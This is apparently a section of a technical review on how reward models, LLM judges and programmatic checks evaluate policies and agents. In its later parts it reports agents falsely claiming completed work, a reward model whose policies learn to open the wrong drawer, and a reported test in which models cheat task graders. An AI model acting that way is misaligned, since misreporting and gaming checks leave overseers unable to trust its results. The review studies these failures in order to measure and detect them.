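A method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 avoids the true reward by building policies whose order is known in advance. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, start from pairs of recorded episodes, one by an expert and one by a worse policy. They train a first policy to imitate the worse episodes and, from the expert episodes, estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a and then acting as the expert would. They then improve the policy repeatedly:

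new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a)/α).

Here Â is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds its average over the current policy's actions, and α limits the size of each change. If Q is exact, every round provably improves the policy until it matches the expert. The team picks several policies from different rounds, runs each one, and computes its return under the candidate reward model. The score, called PPAC, is the Spearman correlation between the policies' order by return and their known order, averaged over starting states.

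They tested it on a grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated running robot:

| Candidate reward | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, running robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 |

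An older measure that only checks pairwise preferences gave the first four rewards a perfect 1.0 on both tasks. STARC scored the shaped reward clearly worse than the true one, although in theory their scores should be equal, so these distances are evidently hard to estimate accurately. The −0.94 for a constant reward probably arises because better agents finish the grid world sooner and so collect the constant fewer times.

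PPAC tests the ranking of whole policies, which is what an evaluator has to get right. But its policies form a single progression from bad to expert, so a reward model could order them perfectly and still overrate a policy that behaves differently. Wang and colleagues accept that a high PPAC score is closer to necessary than sufficient, and that the guarantee weakens when there are too few episodes to estimate Q well.

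### Why low error can still lead to a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the gap in value between the best policy and the one that optimization produces.

A reward model with low average error can still misrank policies if the data barely cover the steps they take. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a harmful policy uses only steps that make up 0.5 percent of the data, each with a true reward of 0. A reward model that gives these steps a 1 and scores all others correctly has an average error of only 0.005. At γ = 0.99, it estimates the harmful policy's return as 100, the highest possible, while the true return is 0. An optimizer would choose this policy, and an evaluator would rank it first even without any optimization.

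A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data contain every possible step. If each possible step makes up at least a fraction d of the data, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/d on any one step. The estimated return is then off by at most ε/(d(1 − γ)), and the regret is at most twice that. With d = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, keeping the regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.000025. For camera images or web pages, where most states never recur, d is practically zero.

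### Dialogue critics

Researchers used learned critics to compare whole systems before LLM judges became common. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used one to compare dialogue systems that handle tasks such as booking a hotel. When a new system is tested on recorded conversations, the customer's next sentence responds to the old system's words rather than the new one's. BLEU, which compares wording with a reference text, also correlated poorly with human judgment.

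The proposed solution was to train a critic on the fixed collection of conversations and use it as an outside evaluator for any dialogue system. The value of a turn equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next turn, so the critic can learn from old conversations without a complete conversation by the new system. Its estimates correlated strongly with human judgments in a trial where users talked to the systems. Like all estimates from logs, they still depend on what the recorded conversations cover.

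### Reward models for robots

Robot reward models watch a video and judge how well the robot carried out an instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each model gave each episode a single progress score from 1 to 5, so errors could not add up across steps. The best model, which had 8 billion parameters and which the team trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, and Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91.

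Accuracy varied greatly with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of episodes and 1.37 on another. This variation is a problem mainly when developers compare policies that ran on different robots or tasks.

In simulation, the accuracy of a reward model correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. This correlation seems stronger than theory would suggest, but most of the reward models were checkpoints of one model, so they probably differed more in overall quality than in the kind of mistake they made. On a real robot, training with the team's reward model raised success at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 percent, compared with 90 percent when a person gave the rewards.

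Other robot reward models score every frame. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, summed the frame scores of three such models over each episode and compared the totals with human ratings of the episodes. The models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs of episodes correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62 percent on tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The low end of that second range is barely better than guessing.

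The models typically erred by rewarding apparent progress. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl the robot was told to avoid, yet the scores keep rising. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to training data that contain few real failures. Describing typical failures to one of the models in words hardly helped, but showing it videos of failures with frame-by-frame scores improved accuracy by about 10 percent on the hardest tasks. Summing the scores may also have caused some of the disagreement, because one of the models had learned to output how far along the task is, and adding up such numbers favors a robot that lingers near the goal.

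Averaging can make up for an evaluator this weak only over a very large number of comparisons. By the earlier formula, detecting a true lead of 55 to 45 percent takes about 6,900 comparisons at 62 percent accuracy and 250,000 at 52 percent. A chatbot can easily produce that many answers, but a robot has to act out every episode, and someone has to reset the objects afterward. Watching the video is a small part of the work, so a learned evaluator saves much less effort here than it does for text.

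Several teams therefore try to replace the robot, rather than the human rater, with a model that generates video of what would happen if a policy acted. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight policies accurately this way, although its predicted success rates were too low. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.937 with a physics simulator, across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The test included only four policies, so much of that correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others. The models *DreamTrue* was compared with often showed the robot succeeding after it had failed to grasp the object, which is another error that overstates progress.

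### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a robot reward model can look accurate and still misrank policies. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were obvious because the robot had achieved little. When the robot had opened the upper drawer instead, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time. These wrong-drawer episodes made up 17 percent of the failures, so they barely affected the overall figure.

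The team then trained the same starting policy on different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures | Change in Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | +0.057 |
| Simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |

Robometer gives the highest score to the policies trained on its scores, although those trained on the simulator's record did at least as well and opened the wrong drawer far less often. This is a form of overoptimization in which the true success rate still rises, so a developer who watched only that rate would see nothing wrong. Robometer also gives nearly the same score to the two groups of policies in the last two rows, neither of which it was used to train, although one group's success rate rose more than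 twice as much as the other's. RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake.

Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy before training, sorting its episodes by type of failure, and averaging the scores for each type. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all episodes, so training should make these failures more common, and it did. This check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. The same sorting would help someone who only wants to rank policies, since a type of failure that scores well will inflate the score of any policy prone to it.

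### Judges of web and software agents

An LLM judge usually evaluates agents that use a browser or write code by reading a record of their actions. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four web agents, then compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those labels. No judge had a precision above 70 percent, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were runs the experts had labeled failures.

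The study also gives success rates for each agent, which show the policy bias directly. These are the results on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Judge's bias | Benchmark's own rules | Rules' bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 | 30.8% | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 | 25.6% | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 | 29.5% | −3.8 |
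| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 | 18.4% | −4.0 |

The judge's scores were too high for every agent and the rules' scores were too low, but both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking. With fewer than 100 runs per agent, the 9-point gap between these two in the experts' scores could be due to chance. The biases are more certain, because the experts, the judge and the rules all scored the same runs.

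Judges often believed what the agent wrote about its own work. One agent failed to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge passed it. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the shopping cart, and the judge reported a purchase. An agent that describes its work confidently can therefore get too much credit on tasks it fails.

Newer judges do better. On 292 of these runs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that a small specialized judge and GPT-5.6 each scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one about 92 percent of the time. At a balanced setting, the small judge's precision was 77 percent. Judges reliably detected pointless repetition but remained poor at detecting harmful side effects, such as an unwanted purchase, though only 19 runs in the sample had any.

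The experts' labels aren't perfect either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had picked a phone screenshot when the task asked for a desktop one. AgentRewardBench would have penalized a judge for correctly marking that run as a failure.

How often a judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), where agents operate desktop applications, the judge agreed with human labels 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent in *ANCHOR* (2026), which checks a similar kind of run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on narrow questions about coding agents, such as which files an agent had read. Agreement was weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because the judge had to keep track of everything the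 agent did over a long log. Judges should make more errors of this kind as agents take on longer tasks.

### Programmatic checks

A program can often test the result of a task directly, by running the code an agent wrote or checking for the file it was told to save. Such checks rarely pass a failed run. In AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 84 percent, well above any judge's, but passed only 56 percent of the successful runs. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

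*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same pattern on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. People reviewed every run that the test scripts had passed and found no errors. Among the runs the scripts had failed, however, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35. One agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only three other names for the mountain. Another had used typed commands instead of the mouse. Rules like these disadvantage policies that solve tasks in ways the rules' writer didn't foresee, and this may be why WebArena's rules underrated Claude by 24 points and Qwen2.5-VL by only 4.

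It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the check has failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models reviewed 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or its cause in 74 of them.

Agents can also game a grading program. The US standards agency NIST (2025) advises evaluators to search the records of runs for cheating, such as an agent solving a task with information it wasn't supposed to have. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in December 2026 tests by the security company Gray Swan, the share of runs in which a model cheated the task grader ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't measure the accuracy of reward models.

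If one policy cheats in 1 percent of runs and another in 60 percent, a check that can't detect cheating will rank them badly, however precise it is on honest work. *AgentLens* (2026) therefore combines programmatic checks of coding agents with a language model's review of the whole run, which makes a narrow check harder to game. These reviews can also be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges looked for cheating in machine learning tasks and agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. Where the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases.
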